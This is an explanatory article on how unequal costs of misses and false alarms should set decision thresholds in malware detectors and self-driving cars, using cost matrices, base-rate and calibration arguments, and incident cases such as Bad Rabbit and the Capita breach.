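# The Cost of Misclassification in Malware Detection and Autonomous Driving

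## Two classifiers and the four possible outcomes

Malware detectors and self-driving cars both act on the output of classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort inputs into categories. A malware detector sorts files into malicious and harmless, and blocks the malicious ones. A driving system sorts what its sensors pick up into categories such as pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs, and steers and brakes accordingly. Both can let something harmful pass or react to something harmless, and these two mistakes rarely do the same amount of damage.

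Machine-learning papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them, often cite malware detection and autonomous driving together as motivation. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) opens with these two applications and face recognition, though its experiments use small benchmark images. It gives the simple example that classifying a malicious program as benign has worse consequences than the reverse. The same ordering seems natural for driving, since failing to brake for a pedestrian is worse than braking for a plastic bag. How far this ordering holds depends on how often each mistake happens, what the system does next and who is in the vehicle's path.

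### From a file to a verdict

Many malware detectors begin by reducing a file to a list of numbers, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, represents each Windows program with 2,568 features. Some are plain facts, such as the file's size, its first four bytes and its entropy (how random its contents look). Others record whether any of 76 strings or string patterns occur in the file, or whether the certificate that signed it is self-signed. Another 88 track the errors and warnings a standard tool produces when reading the file's structure, because packed or modified malware often does not parse cleanly. These features don't prove that a file is malicious, but a model trained on many labeled files combines them into a score that represents how likely it is to be.

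The system turns a score into an action by using a decision threshold, blocking files that score above it and letting the rest run. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a threshold in use. On 24 October 2017 a user in St Petersburg downloaded Bad Rabbit, a new piece of ransomware (malware that holds a victim's data hostage for payment) disguised as a Flash update. Windows Defender Antivirus flagged the file as suspicious and queried Microsoft's cloud service, where models using the file's metadata also rated it suspicious, but not enough to block. The service then had the user's machine lock the file and upload it. Within seconds a neural network classified it as malware with a probability of 81.6%. Microsoft had set the default threshold at 90% to avoid blocking legitimate programs, so the ransomware ran.

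Meanwhile the service ran its own copy in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and recorded what the program did. A second network, which used this behaviour as well as the file's static features, scored the file at 90.7%, just enough to block it. When a tenth customer encountered the file, 14 minutes after the first, Defender blocked it, but nine customers had already run it. Microsoft pointed out that a customer willing to accept more false alarms could have chosen a lower threshold, and the original score might then have protected even the first victim.

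The case is old, but the product still has a layered design. Microsoft's documentation lists lightweight models on the user's machine, local analysis of behaviour, generic and heuristic detection of common malware, and larger models in the cloud.

### From sensor data to a manoeuvre

In a driving system, classification is a middle step in a longer chain. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and a localisation layer works out where the car is on a map. The perception system detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, a planning module generates a trajectory for the car, and a control layer converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and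 braking.

An error in the middle of this chain may or may not affect the final output. If perception labels a van as a lorry, the plan may come out the same. If it misses a pedestrian, the plan will not account for that person. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a related criticism, that engineers may tune perception modules to detection metrics only weakly related to planning. Driving software also has thresholds, though they are harder to identify than Microsoft's 90%, because at some point between a faint lidar return and a hard brake it has to treat the evidence as sufficient.

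The industry is partly moving away from this design. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced its whole stack in 2024 with a single neural network that turns camera input into vehicle controls, an approach called end-to-end driving. Waymo, the robotaxi operator that began as Google's self-driving project, has kept more of the intermediate structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses sensor data into objects and learned representations, another that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories, and a separate onboard validation layer that checks those trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer a "hard backstop" against plans that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says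 there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour a company with its head start.

The design of a driving system affects what an engineer can count as a classification error. If the system produces an explicit list of objects, the engineer can compare it with what was really on the road. A purely end-to-end system produces no such list, so the engineer can judge only the manoeuvre, by checking whether the car braked when it should have and whether it braked when it should not have.

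### Counting the four outcomes

In a hypothetical batch of 10,100 files, 100 are malicious, and a detector flags 99% of the malicious files and 1% of the clean ones. The proportions come from an example in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 99 true positives (hits) | 1 false negative (miss) | 100 |
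| **Harmless** | 100 false positives (false alarms) | 9,900 true negatives | 10,000 |

The *detection rate*, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 99/100, or 99%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, here 100/10,000, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 99/199, or just under 50%. About half of the detector's alarms are therefore false, even though its other two rates look excellent. Those two rates each come from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how common malware is. Precision uses both rows, so it falls as malware gets rarer.

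The same table applies to driving if a harmful case is a situation that calls for action, such as a child stepping off the kerb, and a flag is a decision to brake or swerve. True negatives are harder to count in driving than in malware detection. A malware detector judges separate files, so it is easy to count the clean ones it correctly left alone. Uneventful driving has no natural unit to count. One could use video frames, seconds or miles, and each choice would give a different false positive rate for the same car. It usually makes more sense to count false alarms per mile or per hour.

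Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A lower threshold turns some misses into hits, as a threshold of 80% would have done for Bad Rabbit, but it also turns some true negatives into false alarms. A higher one does the reverse. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the system flags nothing and both rates are zero to the corner where it flags everything and both are 100%. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal between those corners, and a useful classifier's curve bows above it, towards a high detection rate at a low false positive rate.

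Any deployed system operates at one point on its curve. The curve shows which combinations of the two rates are available, but the choice among them depends on the harm of each error and on how common harmful cases are. A curve can also look excellent when precision is poor, as it did when Arp and colleagues drew one for data with one attack per hundred harmless cases. They add that a threshold picked from a test-set curve may be hard to reproduce in operation, where the data are more varied.

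### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is the most familiar measure of a classifier, but it is close to the worst for these purposes. The detector in the table has an accuracy of (99 + 9,900)/10,100, or 99.00%. A program that flags nothing would catch no malware but have a higher accuracy, 99.01%, because it would be right about the 10,000 clean files and wrong about only the 100 malicious ones.

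The same effect appears in real data from an experiment by Arp and colleagues. They trained a classifier for Android malware twice, each time with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets the first time and 1,000 from Google's own store the second time. With one well-known set of features, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.0%, a drop that is easy to overlook in a results table. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, which means that misses per thousand malicious apps rose from 36 to 154. The first classifier had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. The web address of Google's store was among the five features that pointed most strongly to a harmless app.

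Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. The detector in the table makes 101 errors: 100 false alarms and one miss. A detector with 50 false alarms and 51 misses would have the same accuracy but let through half the malware. Which detector is better depends on the costs of a miss and a false alarm, which accuracy does not take into account.

Both problems also arise in driving. Most moments of driving call for no emergency response, so a car that never made one would be right nearly all the time. Serious crashes are rarer still; Waymo's latest safety comparison with human drivers (2026) draws on more than 220 million driverless miles. Malware benchmarks can hide how rare malware is. EMBER2024, for instance, has equal numbers of malicious and benign files from every week of collection, which is convenient for training and comparing models. But as Arp and colleagues note, people install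 malware much less often than experiments tend to assume, and precision measured on a balanced set will overstate the precision a user can expect.

### Security and safety

The rates in the table describe a fixed population of cases, but whether it stays fixed depends on where the harmful cases come from. In a *security* problem, an opponent chooses the inputs and adapts to the defence, whereas in a *safety* problem, hazards arise unintentionally.

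Malware detection is a security problem. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) write in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* that attackers keep modifying their malware to change what it does and to evade detection. A measured detection rate therefore goes out of date. Misses are also not random, because an attacker who finds one file that gets through can send it to thousands of people. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first. Arp and colleagues recommend that evaluations in most cases assume an adaptive adversary, one who studies the particular system and looks for its weaknesses. False alarms are more like a safety problem, because the author of a clean program normally has no wish to see it blocked.

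Driving is mainly a safety problem rather than a security one, since a pedestrian in an odd costume is not trying to defeat the perception system. The difficulty is the variety of rare situations, such as abrupt cut-ins and unusual construction layouts, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe as a long tail with too many cases for engineers to write a rule for each. Deliberate attacks are also possible. In the simulator experiments of *AD$^2$* (2026), attackers who tampered with only some of the camera frames could significantly degrade the driving of end-to-end systems, though this leaves open how often anyone would exploit the vulnerability on a street. Safety and security are easy to conflate, as when *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) describes driving as safety-critical and then uses that to argue for defences in security-sensitive systems. They need different evidence, because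 many miles of ordinary driving can show how often a car fails by accident but are a poor guide to what would happen if somebody set out to make it fail.

### Time to decide, and what follows an error

A malware detector can often delay its decision. By default, Microsoft's antivirus can hold a suspicious file for 10 seconds while it queries the cloud, and an administrator can add up to 50 more. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in 10 seconds, which limits the models that can control it. Waymo uses vision-language models, which interpret images with the help of general knowledge, for hints about strange scenes. It finds them too slow for real-time control and uses faster components for that.

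Malware detectors and self-driving cars also have different fallbacks when a classifier is unsure. Holding a file for a few seconds does little harm, but Microsoft's software cannot hold it indefinitely. If time runs out without a verdict, the software lets the file run and risks missing malware. A moving car has no similarly neutral option, since even stopping can be dangerous with traffic behind it. Waymo relies on its validation layer to reject dangerous plans, while supervised systems such as Tesla's rely on a human driver who must be ready to take over instantly. *AD$^2$* proposes a backup controller that would park the car safely once it detects an attack, but leaves building one to future work.

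An administrator can usually release a file that the detector blocked by mistake, but nobody can go back and stop ransomware that has already run. In 2017 Microsoft was still working on ways to return infected machines to a healthy state. In driving, neither kind of error can be reversed once it has led to a collision. "There is no click reboot or reload or refresh", Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios.

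Errors in the two fields also harm different people. Berruz Chungata and colleagues list data loss and downtime as the damage from missed malware, and inconvenience and lost trust as the damage from false alarms. Most of this harm falls on the detector's own users, although the maker of a wrongly blocked program suffers too. An organisation that dislikes the balance between misses and false alarms can ask for a more aggressive setting. A robotaxi's passengers agreed to the ride, but its errors can also harm the cyclist beside it or the driver behind it, who did not agree to it and cannot change the car's thresholds.

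## From unequal costs to a decision threshold

The right decision threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Elkan (2001) showed in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* how to calculate it from a cost matrix, a table that gives the harm of each mistake by true and predicted class.

### The expected-cost rule

In the simplest cost matrix, correct decisions cost nothing, a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a miss costs $C_{FN}$. Suppose that a file has a probability $p$ of being malicious. Blocking it is a mistake only if it is clean, so the expected cost of blocking is $(1-p)C_{FP}$. Letting it run is a mistake only if it is malicious, so the expected cost of that is $pC_{FN}$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)C_{FP} < pC_{FN}$, which rearranges to

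$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss does as much harm as 500 false alarms, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%, and the detector should block even a file that is 99.7% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so we need to judge how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss, but we don't have to put a monetary value on either mistake. Correct decisions can also cause harm. For example, a car that brakes hard for a real pedestrian may hurt its passengers. Each cost in the formula should therefore be the extra harm of the mistake compared with the right decision in the same situation. Elkan also requires this extra harm to be positive. If blocking a clean file did no more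 harm than leaving it alone, the best policy would be to block everything, and we wouldn't need a classifier.

It is easy to measure costs from inconsistent baselines. Elkan found this mistake in a cost matrix published with a set of German loan applications. The matrix assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The cost of 1 represents lost profit, yet the matrix leaves that profit out when the bank earns it. A malware team would make a similar mistake if it assigned each miss a cost of 500 for the damage done and also credited each hit with 500 for the damage prevented. This would count the same damage twice and make the threshold about half the correct value.

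The cost ratio can vary from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank that refuses a card payment gains 20 dollars if the payment was fraudulent, because refusing it may prevent further fraud, and loses 20 dollars if it was legitimate, because refusing it annoys the customer. If the bank approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount on a legitimate purchase and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a 100-dollar payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a 1,000-dollar payment when it exceeds about 4%. By the same reasoning, the threshold for flagging a suspicious file should be lower on a hospital's records server than on a spare laptop.

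### Why the probabilities need to be calibrated

The rule compares a probability with a threshold, but a classifier's score may not be a probability. Scores are *calibrated* if, for example, about 1% of the files that score 1% are malicious. When the costs are very unequal, scores must be well calibrated at the extreme low end of the scale. If a model assigns 0.1% to a group of files of which 0.4% are malicious, it is off by only 0.3 percentage points, but with a threshold of 0.2% it will pass all of those files when it should block them. The error is also hard to notice, because 10,000 such files would contain 40 malicious ones instead of the predicted 10.

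Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as independent evidence, tends to produce scores too close to 0 or 1, but it usually ranks cases in the right order. Elkan proposes keeping the ranking and finding by experiment which score corresponds to the probability threshold.

Scores can also be wrong because the training data contained a different proportion of malware from the files that the detector meets in use. Elkan derived a correction for this, which is simplest in terms of odds. If $b$ is the base rate in training and $b'$ the base rate in use, a probability $p$ becomes $p'$, where

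$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a model trained on a balanced benchmark, such as the EMBER2024 files of Joyce and colleagues, scores a file as 90% likely to be malicious, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one file in a thousand is malicious in use, the true odds are 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. By the same correction, the threshold of 0.2% corresponds to a model score of about 67%.

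This makes it hard to infer from a company's threshold how it weighs the two kinds of error. If the scores of Microsoft's neural network were true probabilities for the files it judged, the 90% threshold that let Bad Rabbit through would make sense only if blocking a legitimate program did nine times as much harm as letting malware run. If the network had instead learned from equal numbers of malicious and legitimate files, and one in a thousand of the files it judged was malicious, the same threshold would make sense only if a miss did 111 times as much harm as a false alarm.

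Elkan's correction assumes that only the proportion of malicious files changes between training and use, and that the malicious files themselves remain similar. Attackers who keep modifying their malware undermine that assumption, so a detector needs recalibrating as well as correcting for the base rate.

Another way to account for costs is to change the training data. A standard learning algorithm is designed to maximize accuracy, which is equivalent to using a threshold of 50%. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of harmless training examples by $p^*/(1-p^*)$ moves this threshold to $p^*$. With a cost ratio of 500, that means keeping one harmless example in 500. He advised against changing the data this way for Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, because it has little effect on what they learn. He recommended training on the unaltered data and applying the threshold afterwards.

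*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* qualifies this advice. With enough data, thresholding a model's probabilities is optimal if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it cannot, the best model itself depends on the cost ratio, and the paper favours weighting training examples by cost. The difference may be small in practice. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compared resampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the cost matrix in one domain, and all three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve.

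### Capping one error when nobody can price it

Sometimes nobody can defend a particular cost ratio. In the *Neyman-Pearson* approach, which comes from statistical hypothesis testing, the designer instead caps one error rate, for example by requiring that the system flag no more than 0.1% of clean files, and then minimises the other subject to that cap. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) gives two reasons to prefer this to the expected-cost rule: it does not require knowing the costs, and it gives explicit control over an error rate.

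A tester can easily lose that control by lowering the threshold until the false positive rate on a sample of clean files reaches the cap. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated this method on 1,000 artificial data sets of 1,000 cases each, with a cap of 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below the cap. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better. The measured rate differs from the true rate by chance, so setting the measured rate exactly at the cap leaves no margin for that difference.

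Their solution is to set aside some clean files during training, score them afterwards and put the threshold high enough to allow for chance. If $n$ clean files are set aside and the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of their scores, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds a cap $\alpha$ is at most

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\alpha^{n-j}.$$

The designer picks the smallest $k$ that brings this below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. With 10,000 clean files and a cap of 0.1%, the obvious method would let 10 files score above the threshold, while the formula allows only 4.

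It also gives a minimum sample size. To be 95% confident of meeting a 5% cap, a designer needs at least 59 held-out examples of the class in question. A 0.1% cap requires 2,995, and a cap of one in 10,000 requires nearly 30,000. At these minimum sizes, the threshold has to be the highest score that any clean file received, which may let a lot of malware through.

Antivirus companies can collect clean files in large numbers, so a cap on false alarms is practical. A cap on misses needs examples of harm, which are scarcer. One of the data sets that Tong and colleagues used had 6,365 records, of which only 60 preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. If half of those are held out, the tightest cap on misses that the method can guarantee with 90% confidence is about 7%. Guaranteeing that a car misses no more than one pedestrian in a thousand would take about 3,000 test encounters. Many video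 frames of the same pedestrian would not count separately, because the method requires independent examples.

Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, found a related problem in an established method of training classifiers under such a cap. The resulting classifiers exceed the cap even on average. Huang attributes this to fitting and evaluating a model on the same data, which gives an overly optimistic estimate of its error.

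Tightening a cap on false alarms lets more malware through, so whoever chooses the cap implicitly accepts some number of misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. A worked example can show how large that number is.

### A million new files

Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 94.48% and a false positive rate of 1% examines a million new files, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 945 malicious files and misses 55, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 clean files. Its precision is 945/10,935, or 8.6%, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

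Compared with having no detector, this one prevents 945 misses but raises 9,990 false alarms. It is worth having only if a miss is more than about 10.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. That condition may be easy to meet for ransomware, but even a detector with such low error rates can do more harm than good if false alarms are harmful enough.

Now suppose a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 85%. The detector catches 850 malicious files, misses 150 and raises 999 false alarms. Precision rises to 46%, and the detector is worth having if a miss costs more than about 1.2 false alarms. The table gives the total cost of each option, measured in false alarms.

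| Cost of one miss | No detector | 94.48% detection, 1% false positives | 85% detection, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 10,265 | 1,749 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 12,740 | 8,499 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 37,490 | 75,999 |

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches 95 more malicious files and adds 8,991 false alarms, so the lower threshold is better only if a miss costs more than about 95 false alarms. This is consistent with the expected-cost rule, because about 1% of the extra flagged files are malicious, and 1% is roughly the rule's threshold when a miss costs 95 false alarms. A company that caps false positives at 0.1% when it could have allowed 1% is implicitly treating a miss as less costly than about 95 false alarms.

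*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the classic version of this argument for software that searches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. The *base-rate fallacy* is ignoring how rare something is when judging what an alarm means. The paper's example is a small office whose computers log a million records a day, including about ten from each of two intrusions. Treating ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 70% of intrusions with the same false alarm rate, the figure would fall only to 58%. If it caught them all but raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms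 would be correct.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a detector more than missed intrusions do. His numbers were assumptions about a hypothetical office, but the conclusion holds whenever harmful events are rare enough. He also cited research on power stations and factories in which operators seemed to lose faith in alarms that were wrong half the time, though he knew of no such experiments in computer security. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones.

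When operators stop trusting alarms, the expected-cost rule becomes harder to apply, because it counts each mistake separately. If an analyst ignores the hundredth alarm of the day, a real attack may go unanswered even though the detector flagged it. The cost of one more false alarm then includes some of the cost of a miss, and it grows with the number of alarms. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that intruders exploit this by trying to get past an alarm system during a building's normal working hours, when its staff are used to false alarms.

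The same arithmetic applies to a car. A driving system that decided ten times a second whether to make an emergency stop would make 36,000 decisions an hour. If its errors were independent, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would cause an unnecessary emergency stop about once every three hours. Real errors tend to come in runs because successive frames show nearly the same scene, but a per-frame error rate that looks tiny may still be unacceptable on the road.

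### Deferring the decision

A system can sometimes delay the choice between acting and not acting. A malware detector can send an uncertain file to a sandbox or a human analyst, and a car can slow down while its sensors gather more evidence. Statisticians call this classification with a reject option.

If sending a file to review costs $d$ and always leads to the right answer, the expected-cost rule gains a second threshold. A file should run if $pC_{FN}$ is less than $d$, be blocked if $(1-p)C_{FP}$ is less than $d$, and go to review otherwise. Suppose a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, and a review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm. The system should then let a file run if its probability of being malicious is below 0.02%, block it above 90%, and review everything in between. A 90% blocking threshold can therefore be sensible even when misses are very costly, if the files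 just below it go to review. The first customer to encounter Bad Rabbit did not have that protection, because the ransomware ran while Microsoft's sandbox was still analysing it.

With these costs, review is worth using only if it costs less than about one false alarm. A slow or unreliable review can easily cost more. Analysts make mistakes, some malware shows no malicious behavior in a sandbox, and a user waiting for a legitimate program loses time even if the system releases it. An attacker can also flood the reviewers with files that are hard to classify.

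Abedalhussain and Lyapuntsova (2026), in *Increasing the Effectiveness of Threat Detection*, measured the workload that one such policy creates. They set the blocking threshold to keep the number of false alarms on clean training files within a fixed limit, scoring each file only with models that had not trained on it. Files with intermediate scores went to a sandbox. To simulate a change in the kind of malware a detector has to classify, they trained on files from one source and tested on files from another. In one direction, the policy had 82% recall and no observed false alarms, but sent 20.9% of files for review. In the other, it had 97% recall and a 0.84% false positive rate, and sent 7.4% of files for review. The policy sent less than half as many files for review as a simpler three-way policy and had higher recall.

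These loads would still be heavy at scale, since 7.4% of a million files is 74,000 sandbox runs. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because the test included few clean files. If a detector flags none of 300 clean files, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. The authors reported confidence intervals for this reason.

The Neyman-Pearson approach also has a version with deferral. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) cap both error rates and minimise the share of cases left undecided. They calculate each class's error rate only over the cases in that class that received a decision, so that a system cannot get a low error rate merely by deciding very few cases. They keep the two rates separate because a single error rate for all decided cases could be low even if the system misclassified most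 of the few malicious files it decided on.

Rava and Gang's method keeps both true error rates under their caps with a probability that the user chooses in advance, and this guarantee survives a change in the base rate. That would be useful for malware, whose frequency is uncertain. But the guarantee holds only if the files within each class keep the same characteristics, which attackers have a strong incentive to change. Rava and Gang tested the method on criminal reoffending and credit default, where this problem is less acute.

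Slowing a car is a different kind of deferral, because it reduces the harm of a mistake as well as giving the system more time to decide. At 30 km/h a car has 36% of the kinetic energy that it has at 50 km/h, so a miss is less dangerous. But slowing also delays the passengers and adds some risk from traffic behind. If a car slowed at every slight uncertainty, this would happen so often that people might prefer not to use it.

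### Scores that ignore costs

Developers often use the *F1 score* to choose between models, or between thresholds for one model. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of hits, false alarms and misses. The formula gives $FP$ and $FN$ the same weight, but turning a hit into a miss lowers the score more than turning a correct pass into a false alarm, because it also reduces $TP$. More importantly, the score doesn't account for the harm that each error does.

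Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, propose a replacement that includes the cost ratio $r$, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}}-1\right)\times\text{recall}+r\,(1-\text{recall}).$$

On a given data set, this score is proportional to $FP + r \times FN$, the total cost of the mistakes, so lower is better. In the example of a million files, the detector has an F1 score of 0.16 at the lower threshold and 0.60 at the higher one, so a developer who relied on F1 would choose the higher threshold. But if a miss costs as much as 500 false alarms, the cost-aware score is 37.5 at the lower threshold and 76.0 at the higher one, which means the higher threshold does about twice as much harm.

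Marwah and colleagues chose thresholds for models on five security data sets, with several cost ratios. Choosing thresholds by their score instead of F1 reduced costs by 49% on average and by up to 86%. These results call for caution because the researchers work at OpenText, a software vendor, and one of the data sets is private. More fundamentally, they judged the thresholds by the same kind of cost that their score minimises, so it was bound to do well against a measure that ignores costs. The savings show how much choosing a threshold by F1 can add to costs if the assumed ratio is right, but they don't help determine the ratio. Marwah and colleagues suggest that a missed ransomware attack may cost several orders of magnitude more than handling a false alarm. For port scanning, in which someone probes a computer for ways in, they think the two costs may be similar or the false alarm may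 even cost more.

A cost-aware score also needs a realistic base rate. If a miss counts as much as 5 false alarms and one file in a thousand is malicious, the detector with the higher threshold has a much lower total cost than the one with the lower threshold. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and clean files, the ranking reverses. There are too few clean files for false alarms to add much to the total, so the lower threshold has a cost of 0.29, against 0.75 for the higher one. A developer who relied on this test set could pick the wrong threshold even with the right formula and cost ratio.

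### Objections to the cost calculation

A decision may need only a rough estimate of the costs, although a common complaint about the expected-cost rule is that nobody knows them. To choose between the two thresholds for a million files, a company only has to know whether a miss costs more or less than 95 false alarms. The choice is the same whether the true figure is 200 or 2,000. When costs are unknown, Maloof uses ROC curves, which do not depend on a cost ratio. Costs can also be estimated from data. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan described work with Bianca Zadrozny on learning to predict the cost of each new case alongside the probability. This works best where past losses are on record, as with card fraud, and is less promising for a type of accident that has hardly ever happened.

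Rare, very large losses are a harder problem because the rule uses the average cost of a miss, and when losses are *heavy-tailed*, a few extreme cases account for most of that average. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 misses cost as much as 10 false alarms each, and the remaining one costs as much as a million false alarms. The average miss then costs as much as about 1,010 false alarms, which puts the threshold at 0.1%. Using the cost of a typical miss instead would put it at 9%. A company that had suffered 300 misses would have a 74% chance of never having seen the expensive kind, so a threshold based on its own records would probably be about 90 times too high.

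One reply is to estimate severity case by case, as in Elkan's card example, and to lower the threshold only where a disaster is possible. A hospital might accept many more false alarms on the machines that hold patient records than on those in its reception area. A separate cap on misses for the most dangerous cases removes the need to estimate an average, although it limits only how often disasters happen, not how large they are. Backups and lower speeds reduce the size of the loss directly. When the worst outcomes are unknown, none of these measures justifies calculating a threshold to several decimal places.

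The rule also leaves open whose costs to count. Elkan's bank has good reason to refuse suspicious payments because it is liable for fraud. If the customer bore the loss instead, and the bank neither gained nor lost by approving a fraudulent payment, the bank's threshold for refusing a 1,000-dollar payment would rise from about 4% to a 67% probability of fraud. The classifier and the harm to society from each fraudulent payment would be the same, but the bank would approve many payments it had previously refused.

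The costs of errors can also differ between an antivirus company and its customers. The company may lose business when it blocks a popular program, while most of the damage from missed ransomware falls on the victim. Letting customers set the threshold reduces this mismatch, but only for customers who understand the setting and only for harm that they suffer themselves.

The usual remedy for harm to outsiders, such as the cyclist beside a robotaxi, is to make the company that sets the threshold pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to include their losses in its cost matrix. This works less well for the heavy-tailed losses described above, because a company can pay only what its assets and insurance cover and has little financial reason to consider losses beyond that. A regulator could instead cap the miss rate, which would not depend on the company's ability to pay. But the regulator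 would need enough examples of dangerous situations to check compliance, and would have to monitor the false alarms that a strict cap produces.

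## What a miss and a false alarm cost in malware detection

The harm from a missed file comes from what the malware does once it runs. Most organisations have further chances to stop it, so the harm depends heavily on their other defences. The harm from a false alarm varies just as widely. It may waste ten minutes if it blocks one person's new program, but it can shut down a hospital if it blocks part of Windows.

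### The layers behind the scanner

A static scan examines a file before it runs. If the file passes, behaviour monitoring tracks what it does, such as reading saved passwords or rewriting thousands of documents. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software does this monitoring and also lets staff cut off an infected machine remotely. Network detection looks for suspicious traffic, such as a laptop contacting an attacker's server. Alerts from all these tools go to a security operations centre, a team of analysts who decide how to respond.

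Suppose a full intrusion does as much harm as 10,000 false alarms, and an infected laptop that has to be cleaned does as much as 20. If later layers stop 95% of the malware that the scanner misses, the average miss does as much harm as 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 20, or 519 false alarms. If they stop only half, it does as much harm as 5,010. Two companies could therefore reasonably set very different thresholds on the same scanner. Multiplying the error rates of separate products is a risky way to estimate the 95%, because malware built to hide from one product may well hide from the others.

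Later layers also have to work faster than the malware. Some ransomware cannot start encrypting until it receives a key from the attacker's server. *Reducing False Negatives in Ransomware Detection* (Bold, Al-Khateeb and Ersotelos, 2022) describes a network filter that recognises this traffic and drops it, so the infected machine never starts encrypting. The paper rates less highly a tool that places decoy files across a disk and alerts the user when something changes one. The tool doesn't stop the ransomware, which may have encrypted many real files before the user reads the alert.

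Attackers often leave defenders no time at this stage. Asahi Group's *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025) describes ransomware that ran simultaneously on several of the Japanese brewer's servers and some of its PCs. But the attacker had entered the network about ten days earlier and spent part of that time searching it, according to the company report quoted in BeverageDaily's *Asahi profit dips after Japan cyberattack, Europe weather woes* (2026). Detection during those ten days could have limited the damage from the original miss, but once encryption began, even an accurate alert would have come too late for many of the files.

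### Capita: 58 hours to answer an alert

Capita is a British outsourcing company that administers pensions for hundreds of organisations. In March 2023, attackers stole data on 6.66 million people from the company, although its EDR software had flagged the intrusion within ten minutes. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an unusually detailed timeline.

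At 07:52 on 22 March an employee's device downloaded a malicious script, probably without the employee noticing. The script fetched Qakbot, which steals passwords and often precedes ransomware, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals use to control machines remotely. At 08:00 the EDR software raised an alert at the second-highest of four priority levels. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of alerts at that level within an hour. Nobody had responded to this one by 12:21, when the attacker logged on with a domain administrator account, which gave them privileged access to the wider network.

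Analysts isolated the device 58 hours after the alert, but by then the attacker no longer needed it. On 29 and 30 March the attacker copied nearly a terabyte of data, and early on 31 March they ran ransomware and reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts.

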